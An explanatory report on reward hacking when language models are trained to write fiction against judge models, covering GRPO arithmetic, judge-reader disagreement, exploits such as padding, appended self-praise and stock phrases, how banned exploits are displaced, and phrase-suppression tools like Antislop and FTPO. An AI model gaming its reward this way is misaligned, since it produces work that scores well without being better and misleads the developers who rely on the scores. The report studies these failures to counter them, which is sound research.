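# Countermeasures against judge exploitation when language models are trained to write fiction

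## How a judge model trains a writing model, and how its errors are exploited

A language model writes a story one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a scorer rates each attempt, and training changes the probabilities so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and text like the low-scoring ones less likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a short program that checks the answer or runs the code. Fiction has no answer to check, so developers often use a second language model as the scorer. In this report, the writing model is the model that learns to write, and the training judge is the model whose scores are its reward.

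Scoring stories with a judge model costs little and can be done at a scale that no panel of readers could match. But the judge's scores are the only information about readers in the reward, so where the judge and readers disagree, training pushes the writing model toward what the judge scores highly.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for this kind of training. Liao, Zhang and colleagues chose it for creative writing in *RLMR* because it needs no separate network to estimate how well a typical draft should score. GRPO estimates this from the scores of the other drafts for the same prompt.

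A step begins with a prompt, say a request for a short story about a lighthouse keeper's last night on duty. The writing model produces a group of drafts. The judge gives each draft a score r_i, and the training program converts the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes a draft more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. For example, four drafts with scores of 6, 7, 8 and 7 have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

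| Draft | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | −1.41 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 1.41 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in draft C and lowers the probability of the tokens in draft A. Drafts B and D don't contribute to the update. The process repeats with the next prompt and continues for thousands of drafts.

Every token in draft C gets the same 1.41, so the update reinforces the tired simile in the second paragraph even if the judge scored the draft highly for its ending. This usually does little harm, because a simile unrelated to the score appears in low-scoring drafts about as often as in high-scoring ones, and the effects cancel over many prompts. They don't cancel if the judge tends to score drafts with such similes slightly higher.

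How slight can that tendency be? Very slight, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps. Scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.0 produce exactly the advantages in the table. When four drafts are about equally good, a tenth of a point for a pretty phrase pushes the writing model as hard as a full point for a better story would. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, under which the same tenth of a point yields an advantage of 0.1. (They train judges, not writers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

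If every draft in a group gets the same score, no draft has an advantage and the writing model learns nothing from the group. Liao and colleagues therefore discard groups in which every draft scores very high or very low, and draw new prompts. Their setup also compares the writing model with a frozen copy of its starting state to limit how far it drifts, which slows good changes as well as bad ones.

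### Kinds of judge

A scalar reward model reads a story and outputs one number. Its makers usually start from a language model, replace the last layer, and train it on pairs of stories in which people have marked the better one. The standard recipe, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, minimises

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the model scores the preferred story one point above the other, σ(1) is 0.73, which amounts to a 73% estimate that readers would prefer it. The loss shrinks as the gap grows in the right direction. Liao and colleagues trained theirs on 200,000 such comparisons. A scalar model gives no reasons, so nobody can look up why a draft got an 8.

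Other judges write a critique before giving a score or verdict. Some are ordinary chat models given instructions, and others are specially trained and called generative reward models. Developers can read the critique, but the verdict may not be based on it. Li and colleagues point out that a judge choosing between two texts has only two options, so it can choose correctly with a bad argument, and training on verdicts alone then reinforces that argument. When they trained a judge without rewarding the quality of its critiques, about 26% of its correct verdicts came with a critique that largely missed the human critic's main point. The share was 17% when they did reward critique quality. The judged texts were general assistant answers, not stories.

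A rubric is a list of criteria in the judge's instructions, such as originality, pacing and believable characters. Naming originality as a criterion does not give a judge the ability to recognise it. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge configurations on pairs of creative texts, with and without a rubric. The rubric raised the agreement of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with human annotators from 53% to 57%, but the other seven configurations stayed the same or did slightly worse.

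A judge can also be pointwise, scoring one draft at a time, or pairwise, picking the better of two. The training program has to turn pairwise picks into a reward. A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which text comes first. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the creative texts, Kimi-K2.6 gave inconsistent verdicts on 11% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and the older GPT-4o-mini on 79%.

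### How often judges agree with readers

Unlike an arithmetic problem, a writing prompt has many good answers, and readers disagree about which ones are good. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, cautions that calling any evaluator of fiction reliable presumes a consensus that does not always exist. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of training models to retell stories, measured this disagreement. Its best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median rating of three human annotators, while the average annotator had a correlation of 0.40 with the other two. A judge can therefore agree with readers about as well as another reader would and still be a poor predictor of what readers in general think.

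*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of how well models judge fiction. It pairs stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum and counts the one with clearly more upvotes as better. On the 2,480 test pairs, guessing would score 50%. The best off-the-shelf judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes 73% of the time, and reward models the team trained on 43,827 further pairs reached 78%. The paper is from March 2026, but the judges it tested are from early 2025 or before, so the 73% describes models of that period.

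Upvotes are a rough measure of quality, as the paper acknowledges, because jokes and famous usernames also attract them. A more serious problem for training is that the upvoted stories were written by people, whereas a training judge scores a model's output. To test their reward model on such output, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed paid readers the stories it rated best and worst. The readers preferred the top-rated story 56.4% of the time, only modestly above the 50% expected by chance, even though the two stories were the extremes of 64. On four of five other collections of writing comparisons, most of them built from model text or edits to it, their best reward model scored between 47% and 54%.

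Newer figures are no higher. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported that a range of open reward models scored 57% to 70% on LitBench and that their own best judge scored just under 70%, though they tested no frontier model. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues found agreement between 51% and 64% on pairs of creative texts, with GPT-5.2 near the bottom. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to pick the preferred story out of four (25% by chance). The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and the paper's own reward model was right 75.0% of the time. Language models proposed many of the labels in that test before people verified them, which may inflate the scores of judges that are also language models. None of these tests covers the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

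One encouraging result comes from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which reports that its judge agreed with human annotators 89.9% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. However, the comparison used only 100 samples, and the judge did worse than the humans on the measures of quality.

Much of the spread in accuracy probably comes from how different the two texts in a pair are. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses 1,800 pairs, in English and Chinese, with no serious grammatical or factual errors and no large differences in length, so the texts differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect. On these harder pairs, prompted judges averaged only 53.9% and scalar reward models 52.7%, though the second average is doubtful because the paper prints almost identical English results for two different reward models. The paper reports 81.8%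 for reward models that reason before they decide, but that is one model's score on the English pairs. Two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%. In LitBench, writing out the reasoning first lowered a trained judge's accuracy from about 78% to 72%. It is still unclear whether writing out the reasoning improves judges of fiction.

The drafts in a GRPO group closely resemble those matched pairs. They come from one model and one prompt, and once the model writes fluently, they contain few errors that would tell them apart. The judge then has to rank the kind of texts on which it does worst, and the GRPO formula amplifies any small differences in its scores.

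Judges also tend to favour AI-written stories. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse when the preferred story was human-written and its rivals came from a model. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human evaluators saw significant differences between human and AI stories on only two of eleven dimensions, while the judge strongly favoured the AI stories. If a judge has 70% agreement and its mistakes are scattered, the writing model would learn slowly. It is a worse problem if the mistakes all favour the same kind of prose, because the model can learn to produce that prose.

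### What counts as judge exploitation

Judge exploitation means raising the training judge's score through features that the judge overrates, without better writing. It is a form of reward hacking, the general term for a model scoring well on its reward while missing the purpose of the task. To make this exact, split the judge's score for a draft into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

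Quality is the score that the intended readers would give on the judge's scale. Bias is the part of the judge's error that follows recognisable features of the text, and noise is the rest. Exploitation is the part of the rise in average score during training that comes from bias. Suppose the judge's average score rises from 7.0 to 8.0 between two checkpoints (saved copies of the writing model), but readers' scores would rise by only 0.3. Noise averages out over many drafts, so the other 0.7 is exploitation. In practice, developers can only estimate quality by asking readers, who disagree, so the 0.7 is at least as uncertain as their estimate.

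A rising score does not show whether the writing model is improving or exploiting the judge. If training stops the model from ending every story on a moral, and readers like the stories better for it, that is a real gain, regardless of the reason in the judge's critique. The same feature can be a gain up to a point and exploitation beyond it, when the score still rises but readers no longer think the stories are getting better. Going from 500 words to 900 may give a character room to develop, and readers approve. Going on to 2,000 may add only descriptions of weather and furniture while the score keeps climbing.

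Random noise in a judge's scores wastes training effort, but the writing model can't learn to exploit it. If a judge gives the same draft a 7 one time and an 8 the next, no habit of style reliably earns the extra point. In pairwise judging, a bias towards one position also acts as noise, provided the training program shuffles the order, because the writing model can't control where its draft appears.

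Tics are harder to trace to the judge. A tic is a word, phrase, construction or device that a model uses far more often than human writers do. Many tics are present before the judge scores any drafts, because the model picked them up in pretraining, when it learns from huge quantities of text, or in fine-tuning on example answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models as writers and as judges of short stories, and found that post-training (everything after pretraining) made their writing more predictable but barely changed their taste for predictable writing as judges. Predictability is broader than any one tic, but the result gives reason not to conclude from a stock phrase in a model's stories that a judge must have rewarded it. Better evidence would be that the phrase becomes more frequent during training, and that the judge scores a draft higher with the phrase than without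 it.

A habit the writing model has inherited can become an exploit. The judge can only reward patterns that the model produces, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) found that the risk of exploitation depends jointly on how often the model produces a pattern and how often the judge accepts it. Exploitation is therefore most likely to start with a habit that the model already has and the judge overrates.

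In writing, the usual exploits are these:

- Length: drafts grow because the judge scores longer ones higher. When Fein and colleagues trained a reward model without balancing the lengths in its data, it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.
- Self-praise: the draft includes a note on its own merits, such as a closing paragraph on how movingly the story handles grief.
- Stock phrases: wording that scores well in one story turns up in all of them.
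- Ornate prose: metaphors and sensory detail pile up until they bury the story.

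## How to tell a removed exploit from one that has moved

A developer can target each of these exploits directly by capping the length, stripping out self-praise, banning stock phrases or penalising metaphors. But the judge still overrates other features, so the writing model may learn to exploit one of those instead. This is called displacement.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of an exploit that moved, in a model that answers general questions. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. At the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model also stated its answers with more confidence (up from 0.80 to 0.84) and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor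 accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who measured only length would have missed both changes and judged the penalty a success. The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and answers without hedges come across as confident.

### Four questions to ask of a remedy

1. Did the targeted feature become rarer?
2. Did any tic that the remedy did not target become more common?
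3. Did a held-out judge, whose scores gave no reward in training, rate the stories higher?
4. Did blinded readers, who did not know which version wrote which story, prefer the result?

All four compare two training runs that start from the same model and use the same prompts and number of steps, but only one run gets the remedy. They need the untreated run because tics come and go during training even without a remedy. If stories mention held breaths twice as often after a ban on endings that state a moral, the increase might have happened without the ban.

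Untargeted tics are the hardest to check, since nobody can list every habit in advance. It helps to compare the frequency of every word and phrase in the two sets of stories, instead of counting a few known tics. Word counts still miss narrative devices, such as a villain who repents after one speech, so somebody has to read the stories to find them. Even then, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a clean result covers only the features the developer measured.

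A held-out judge is more useful when it disagrees with the training judge. If its scores fall while the training judge's rise, something has gone wrong. If both rise, the stories may be better, or the two judges may share an error, which is a real risk because many judges favour AI-written prose.

Human readers' judgments are the best evidence, but they cost the most to collect. Chance can move the result of 100 comparisons by up to about ten percentage points either way, so 56 votes out of 100 for the treated stories establishes very little. Detecting a true preference of 55% takes at least 400 comparisons.

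### Why a fall in the targeted feature proves little

Most remedies act directly on the exploited feature. If a program rejects every draft that contains the word "tapestry", the word disappears whether or not the stories improve. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that its model wrote shorter drafts with less appended self-praise than a comparison model did, but those two measures cannot show whether another exploit became more common.

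Developers who edit the judge often use an even weaker check, testing only whether the edited judge still favours long texts in a fixed collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a collection can distinguish a removed bias from a displaced one. Their proof sets up four cases that differ only in the model that training starts from. Everything measurable on the collection is identical across the cases, including the true quality of every text. After training, one case is a clean success, one is a success with a new bias, one is a displacement, and one has lower quality but no new bias. Scores on the collection don't reveal these differences because training moves each model toward texts that the collection does not represent.

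They also prove that a developer can separate the four cases by measuring the quality and other biases of what the models write after training, provided the list of biases is complete. They surveyed 30 published remedies, mostly for biases such as length in general assistants, and none came with enough evidence to rule out displacement. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve reported better quality after training but not what happened to a stated list of other biases, and thirteen did not measure the change in quality after training.

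Adapted to stories, their classification looks like this:

| Blinded readers' verdict | Other tics steady | Another tic more common |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Exploit removed | Real gain, partly displaced |
| No different | Remedy made no difference | Displacement |
| Worse | Remedy cut something of value | Harmful displacement |

The top right cell is easy to mistake for a clean success, because the readers are happier and the targeted tic is gone.

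### Which exploit comes next

Why does one habit take over and not another? *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, by Xuanyi Lyu, Yuezhou Zhao and Qing Qin of Columbia University, combines the model's habits and the judge's errors in one formula:

exposure = (how often the model produces the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

The second rate is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. The number of undeserved rewards the pattern receives per training step is its exposure times the number of responses in the step. The pattern that receives the most per step should become established first.

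The team tested this on mathematics, where a program can count the judge's mistakes. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) solved problems with whole-number answers, and a judge model compared each answer with the correct one. The team chose 14 patterns that contain no mathematics but that some judges mark as correct. The model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the team fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The team rotated these rates across three versions of the model, so that a pattern common in one version was rare in another while each judge's weaknesses stayed the same.

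The team recorded every exposure before training began, then did 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps each against seven judges. In 12 runs the model learned to exploit its judge. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and it was the model's most frequent pattern in only 2. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation set in.

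All 12 cases came from hard problems. The judges accepted only about a fifth of the responses to these problems early in training, so an accepted exploit scored well above its group's average and received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy problems.

The most relevant evidence on displacement comes from four runs that repeated earlier ones but added a rule rejecting one pattern, whatever the judge's verdict. In two of them, the team blocked the pattern that the judge wrongly accepted most often, and the model still exploited the same other pattern as in the earlier runs. In the remaining two, the team blocked the pattern that the model had exploited earlier. The model exploited a different one instead, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

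The model still learned to exploit the judge in all four runs, even though the blocked pattern could earn no reward. Counting that pattern would have made all four runs look like successes.

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would dominate in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, barely above the judge's initial acceptance rate of 26% for all responses. A pattern becomes more common only when the judge rewards it more often than the average draft in its group, so this one stayed flat and another overtook it.

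One exploit can replace another even when no countermeasure is applied. Once nearly every draft in a group contains the same exploit, it no longer earns an advantage, and only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it. In five runs with nothing blocked, a second pattern took hold after the first, and each time the judge had a higher false-positive rate for the later one. A test of a countermeasure therefore needs an untreated run for comparison, because the first exploit might have been replaced anyway.

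### A worked example with stories

This example uses invented rates for three habits: ending on a moral, having a character release a breath she didn't know she was holding, and explaining the plot in a letter from a dead relative.

| Habit | Share of drafts | Wrongly rewarded | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral ending | 20% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Held breath | 5% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Letter from the dead | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

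With 500 drafts per step, the judge gives about 4.5 undeserved rewards to the letters and 30 to moral endings, so banning letters would change almost nothing. A developer who tested only the judge would still pick out the letters as its worst flaw.

If the developer bans moral endings instead, held breaths become the leading exploit, with 20 undeserved rewards per step. If moral endings would have taken over at step 60, and the delay before an exploit takes over is inversely proportional to its exposure, as it roughly was in the mathematics runs, then held breaths take over at step 90. If the developer also bans held breaths, the letters don't take over until about step 400, so two bans are enough if training stops at step 300.

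So a developer can sometimes succeed by blocking exploits one at a time, as long as few habits have a high exposure and the run is short. But real habits are less independent than these. A story has to end somehow, and a model that can no longer end on a moral may end on a held breath. If that raises the share of drafts that end this way from 5% to 10%, the exposure of held-breath endings becomes 0.08, more than moral endings had originally.

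Applying the formula from mathematics to fiction is an inference. The experiment used one small model, planted patterns and a judge that answered yes or no, and each response was assigned to at most one pattern. A story can contain several patterns at once, such as a moral, a held breath and a letter. When a judge scores out of ten, there is also no sharp line between rewarding a habit and not rewarding it.

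The closest evidence from fiction comes from two training runs in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). Both runs trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on the LitBench story prompts, with a reward model from the LitBench project as the judge. In the run without a countermeasure, the reward kept rising while the score on a separate creative writing benchmark, marked by a different judge model, peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt, and no developer would have put that word on a list of words to check for beforehand.

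In the other run, a language model read a sample of drafts every five steps and wrote penalties for bad habits in the high-scoring ones. It identified excessive length at step 25, stakes inflated to cosmic scale at step 40, sentimental epilogues at step 50 and villains who reform instantly at step 95, and it was still finding new habits at step 180. This sequence is consistent with displacement, but also with slow detection, because the system could add only one penalty at a time and some of the habits may have been there all along. The final benchmark score was 60.5, well above the untreated run's. However, the same language model wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, and no blinded readers compared the stories, so the improvement still needs independent confirmation.

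Penalizing detected exploits can reduce total exploitation rather than shift it to other forms. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of models that cheat on programming tasks, the reward included a fixed penalty whenever a detector found cheating. With larger penalties, the total rate of cheating fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on one separate benchmark and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another, so the model did not just switch to other ways of cheating on those benchmarks. This is easier to establish in programming, where a researcher can check whether a solution really works, than in fiction, where no equivalent check can measure the total exploitation in a story.

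### Repairing the judge instead

Banning an exploit leaves the judge's error in place. If the judge still overrates morals, the writing model is rewarded for any version the ban misses, such as a grandmother who delivers the moral in dialogue. Correcting the judge lowers its false-positive rate, but whether the exploit disappears or moves depends on how many versions the correction covers.

If retraining cuts the rate at which the judge wrongly rewards moral endings from 30% to 5% and changes nothing else, the exposure of moral endings drops from 0.06 to 0.01. Held breaths then have the highest exposure, at 0.04, so the exploit has moved, as it did under the ban. If instead all three habits scored well because the judge overrates any passage that tells readers what to feel, correcting that fault might bring all three rates down to 10%. The exposures would then be 0.02 for moral endings, 0.005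 for held breaths and 0.001 for letters. Moral endings would still have the highest exposure, but it would be a third of what it was, and no other habit would have taken their place. Unlike a ban, the corrected judge could also still reward the occasional moral that suits its story.

Baldo and colleagues tried correcting individual errors in a reward model for mental health counselling, not fiction. Their first run had produced a list of 20 habits that the reward model seemed to score highly. They built about 15,000 new training pairs, each ranking a high-scoring reply with none of these habits above a reply with at least one. They added these to the original set of roughly 30,000, retrained the reward model, and then trained the counselling model again. As in the first run, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

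Most of the exploits in the new run were different. Much of the original list had been various kinds of padding, but one of the new exploits was a one-word reply such as "Night." A few old exploits remained, including stacking several questions into one reply. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons had hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so the usual check did not reveal the new exploits.

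OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes both kinds of remedy for a single tic. The company's chat models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that reward scored answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. Mentions had also grown in answers that did not use the personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the coding tool Codex to suppress the creatures. The post explains how users can remove that instruction to bring the goblins back. Staff also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tics, which a count of goblins alone would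 have missed.

### When readers like the replacement

Suppose a ban on moral endings leads the writing model to end on a plain physical detail, such as a coat still on its hook, and blinded readers prefer the new stories 60% to 40%. The model has replaced one habit with another, but the remedy has still worked if readers like the new endings as much as the judge's score implies, because the judge is then not overrating them. In their classification, Lamparth and colleagues likewise do not count a shift against a remedy if the new feature affects true quality.

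These readers compared single stories, but a tic becomes a problem only when it recurs across many. OpenAI remarks that one "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming". Ending a story with a coat on a hook may also work once, but by the sixth story the reader expects it. A judge that scores one draft at a time cannot catch this repetition, because it scores the sixth story without access to the other five.

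In a fairer test, each reader gets ten stories from each version and says which set they would rather go on reading. If readers prefer the new version one story at a time but not ten at a time, the ending is good but the model overuses it. The developer should then make the ending less frequent rather than ban it, since a ban would lose the improvement and encourage another replacement. How much less frequent depends on how many of the model's stories the audience reads. An editor reading three hundred submissions will notice repetition that someone who asks for a single bedtime story won't.

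## Banning phrases during generation and training them out

Stock phrases are the easiest exploit to attack directly because a program can find overuse by counting. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) offers the most complete tools for this. It introduces a program that lists a model's overused phrases (which it calls slop), a sampler that blocks them while the model writes, and a training method that makes the model less likely to write them. None of these tools uses a judge's score to decide what to remove, so a judge's bias can't affect what they remove, but they don't reduce that bias either.

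### Finding the overused phrases

The program compares how often a pattern p occurs in a model's stories and in human writing:

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

For each model, the team generated 2,000 stories from Reddit writing prompts. They checked single words against wordfreq, a library of word frequencies from sources such as Wikipedia, news and film subtitles. For sequences of two or three words they used Reddit stories and the old books in Project Gutenberg. They dropped function words from these sequences, so "heart hammered ribs" covers "her heart hammered against her ribs" and close variants. Some of the ratios for Google's Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, were:

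| Word or sequence | Times as frequent as in human writing |
|---|---|
| elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

Some phrases are also common in absolute terms. Mistral Small 3.1 wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 prompts. But a word that people almost never write can have an enormous ratio of model use to human use after only a handful of appearances. "It's not X, it's Y" was only 6.3 times as common in some models' writing as in human writing. Because people already use it a lot, it probably annoys more readers than "unsettlingly" does.

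The lists also pick up words that are not tics. Of the 67 models the team profiled, 73% had "nodded" among their 120 most overrepresented words, and 82% had "muttered". Human novelists use these words too, but much of wordfreq comes from outside fiction, so any fiction writer would seem to overuse them. "Addendum" was on 75% of the lists, probably because several prompts asked for mock official reports. Banning such words takes ordinary vocabulary away from the model. Paech and colleagues recommend that a person check the list before anyone deploys it, and their software accepts a list of exceptions.

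### Blocking a phrase while the model writes

The sampler works as follows:

1. The model writes one token at a time, and the program stores each token along with the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. After each token, the program checks whether the text contains a complete banned phrase.
3. If it does, the program goes back to the first token of the phrase and lowers that token's probability: p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s).
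4. A filter called min-p discards every candidate whose probability is below a set fraction of the top candidate's, and the program draws again from the rest.
5. If the same token comes up again, the program lets the phrase stand and ignores it from then on, which prevents an endless loop.

The ban strength s ranges from 0 to 1. Setting s = 0.1 multiplies the token's probability by 10^(−1), reducing it to a tenth of its original value. Setting s = 0.5 multiplies it by 10^(−5), reducing it to 1/100,000 of that value.

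Suppose the model has written "Her heart hammered against her ribs". The program returns to the point just after "Her", where "heart" had a probability of 0.6 and "hands" 0.1. At s = 0.1, "heart" drops to 0.06. "Hands" is now more likely, but "heart" still has a good chance, and the cliché may still follow. At s = 0.5, "heart" drops to 0.000006 and the filter removes it. The penalty also affects harmless sentences that would have continued from "heart" at that point. The word remains available everywhere else in the story.

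A mild ban lets a phrase through when the text needs it. In a worked example from the paper's appendix, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the ban list. Before the ban is applied, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "mural". The min-p filter removes candidates with less than a tenth of the top candidate's probability, so it removes "mural" and keeps "tapestry". With s = 0.5, "tapestry" would fall to about 0.00001, and the filter would remove it, so the model would have to open the essay differently.

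The team tested this by telling the model to use a banned phrase exactly three times in a story. At s = 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrase in these stories while removing about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary ones. Only s = 1 guarantees 100% removal, even when the user asks for the phrase.

Token banning, the older and cruder method, sets the probability of a phrase's first token to practically zero everywhere. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "catatonic" also removes "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. A list of 8,000 items removes so many common tokens that the writing becomes repetitive, misspelled and incoherent. The quality score fell from 68 out of 100 for the unmodified model to 28 with token banning, while the sampler scored slightly above the unmodified model.

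The sampler can also block sentence patterns. The team wrote regular expressions (search patterns with variable parts) for "It's not X, it's Y" and similar constructions, and with these blocked, stories by Qwen3-4B contained no matches. Every expression requires a negation such as "not", "isn't" or "no longer", so the sampler doesn't block "It was less a house than a wound", which makes the same rhetorical contrast.

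The sampler's main drawback is that it slows generation, because the model has to rewrite part of the text each time the sampler detects a banned phrase. With 1,000 items on the list, output per second fell by 69%, so a story took about three times as long. With 8,000 items it fell by 96%, so a story took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because few users need such long lists and a tighter integration with the generation software would be faster.

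### Training the phrases out

The sampler doesn't change the model, so the phrases return whenever someone runs the model without it. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) instead trains the model on the sampler's interventions.

Each intervention yields one training example for FTPO. In the paper's illustration, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are alternatives that passed the min-p filter: "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". If no coherent alternative exists, the program discards the event, according to Paech's software documentation, *Auto-Antislop*.

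Training acts on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as probable. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, has three terms:

L = L_pref + λ_target · L_target + λ_nontarget · L_nontarget

The preference term, L_pref, pushes each chosen token above the rejected one. If Δ is the chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, the penalty is log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), where the margin m is 2 by default. The penalty is about 5.0 when the chosen token trails by 3 and about 1.3 when it leads by 1. L_pref is a weighted average of these penalties. A token's weight shrinks as its lead grows and reaches zero at a lead of 2, so training stops pushing the chosen token once it is about 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one.

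When the team effectively disabled the cut-off, 98% of banned phrases disappeared, but the quality score fell from 68 to 20 and the model began to repeat single words.

L_target limits how far the chosen and rejected tokens move from their original logits. They can shift by 0.5 without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The term has to be weak because an overused phrase usually begins with the model's most probable token, and removing it takes a large change. Without L_target, quality fell to 40. With the term at eight times its usual strength, quality rose slightly to 70, but only 56% of the phrases disappeared.

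L_nontarget penalizes any change, however small, to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. It applies to logits rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to one. If "Elara" falls from 90% to 5%, the probabilities of other names must rise, and a penalty on changed probabilities would resist that. A penalty on logits lets the probabilities shift while the logits of unrelated words stay the same.

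The usual alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), also trains a model to favour chosen continuations over rejected ones, but it has no cut-off once the chosen one is ahead. The team trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same data:

| Method | Items on list | Suppression | Quality | Long stories | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
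| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO performs better at every list size, and the model runs at full speed afterwards. The comparison slightly understates DPO's performance, because DPO has a setting for how closely the model must stay to its original state. With that setting at its tightest, on a list of 1,000 items, DPO lost less than 1% in quality and still removed about 75% of the phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO's results also vary by model. It removed 89% of the phrases from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B, where the team trained just the output layer because the model was prone to damage.

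GPT-5 rated the quality of the shorter stories, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the long ones, which ran to about 30,000 tokens. *Anti-slopping*, an account by Thoughtworks, which employs one of the researchers, states that GPT-5 stood in for human graders. Neither model's score was a reward in training, so both models count as held-out judges. But five of the six criteria in GPT-5's instructions concern damage to the writing: spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency of tense and perspective, and repetition. The sixth covers overall quality. A steady score therefore shows that FTPO did not break the model, but it is weak evidence that readers would enjoy the stories more. Removing 92% of the listed phrases raised the score by about one point. Paech and colleagues call for future work to repeat the quality measurements with human raters.

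### What takes the place of a banned phrase

The replacement always comes from the model's own next most probable words. Suppose a model names its heroine Elara 60% of the time, Elowen 20%, and spreads the remaining 20% over many other names. If the sampler removes Elara, Elowen's share rises from 20% to 50%. FTPO should do better, because it promotes several alternatives at once and the software discards some examples in which the same alternatives keep recurring. But those alternatives still come from the words the model already rates most probable.

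Paech's software can look for such replacements. It profiles the model, generates new stories with the ban in force, and profiles those too. According to a comment in the paper's configuration file, further rounds catch slop that "emerges after the initial set is banned". But the published configuration for the 2,000-item list sets every quota for later additions to zero, so all the items (1,000 words, 500 pairs and 500 three-word sequences) come from the profile of the unmodified model. The paper does not list the phrases that became more common after the ban.

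The paper does include one profile of an FTPO-trained model. It compared models and human authors by their 200 most overrepresented words and phrases, and the FTPO version of Gemma 3 12B was closer to the human authors than any other model was. This is evidence that the training did not simply replace one set of typical AI phrases with another, since that would have left the model grouped with the other AI models. However, the comparison uses only the ranking of the phrases, not how overrepresented they are, so the model's new top phrases could be twice as common as in human text or 500 times as common.

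The steady word variety in the table doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can use as many different words as before and still put the same new phrase in every story.

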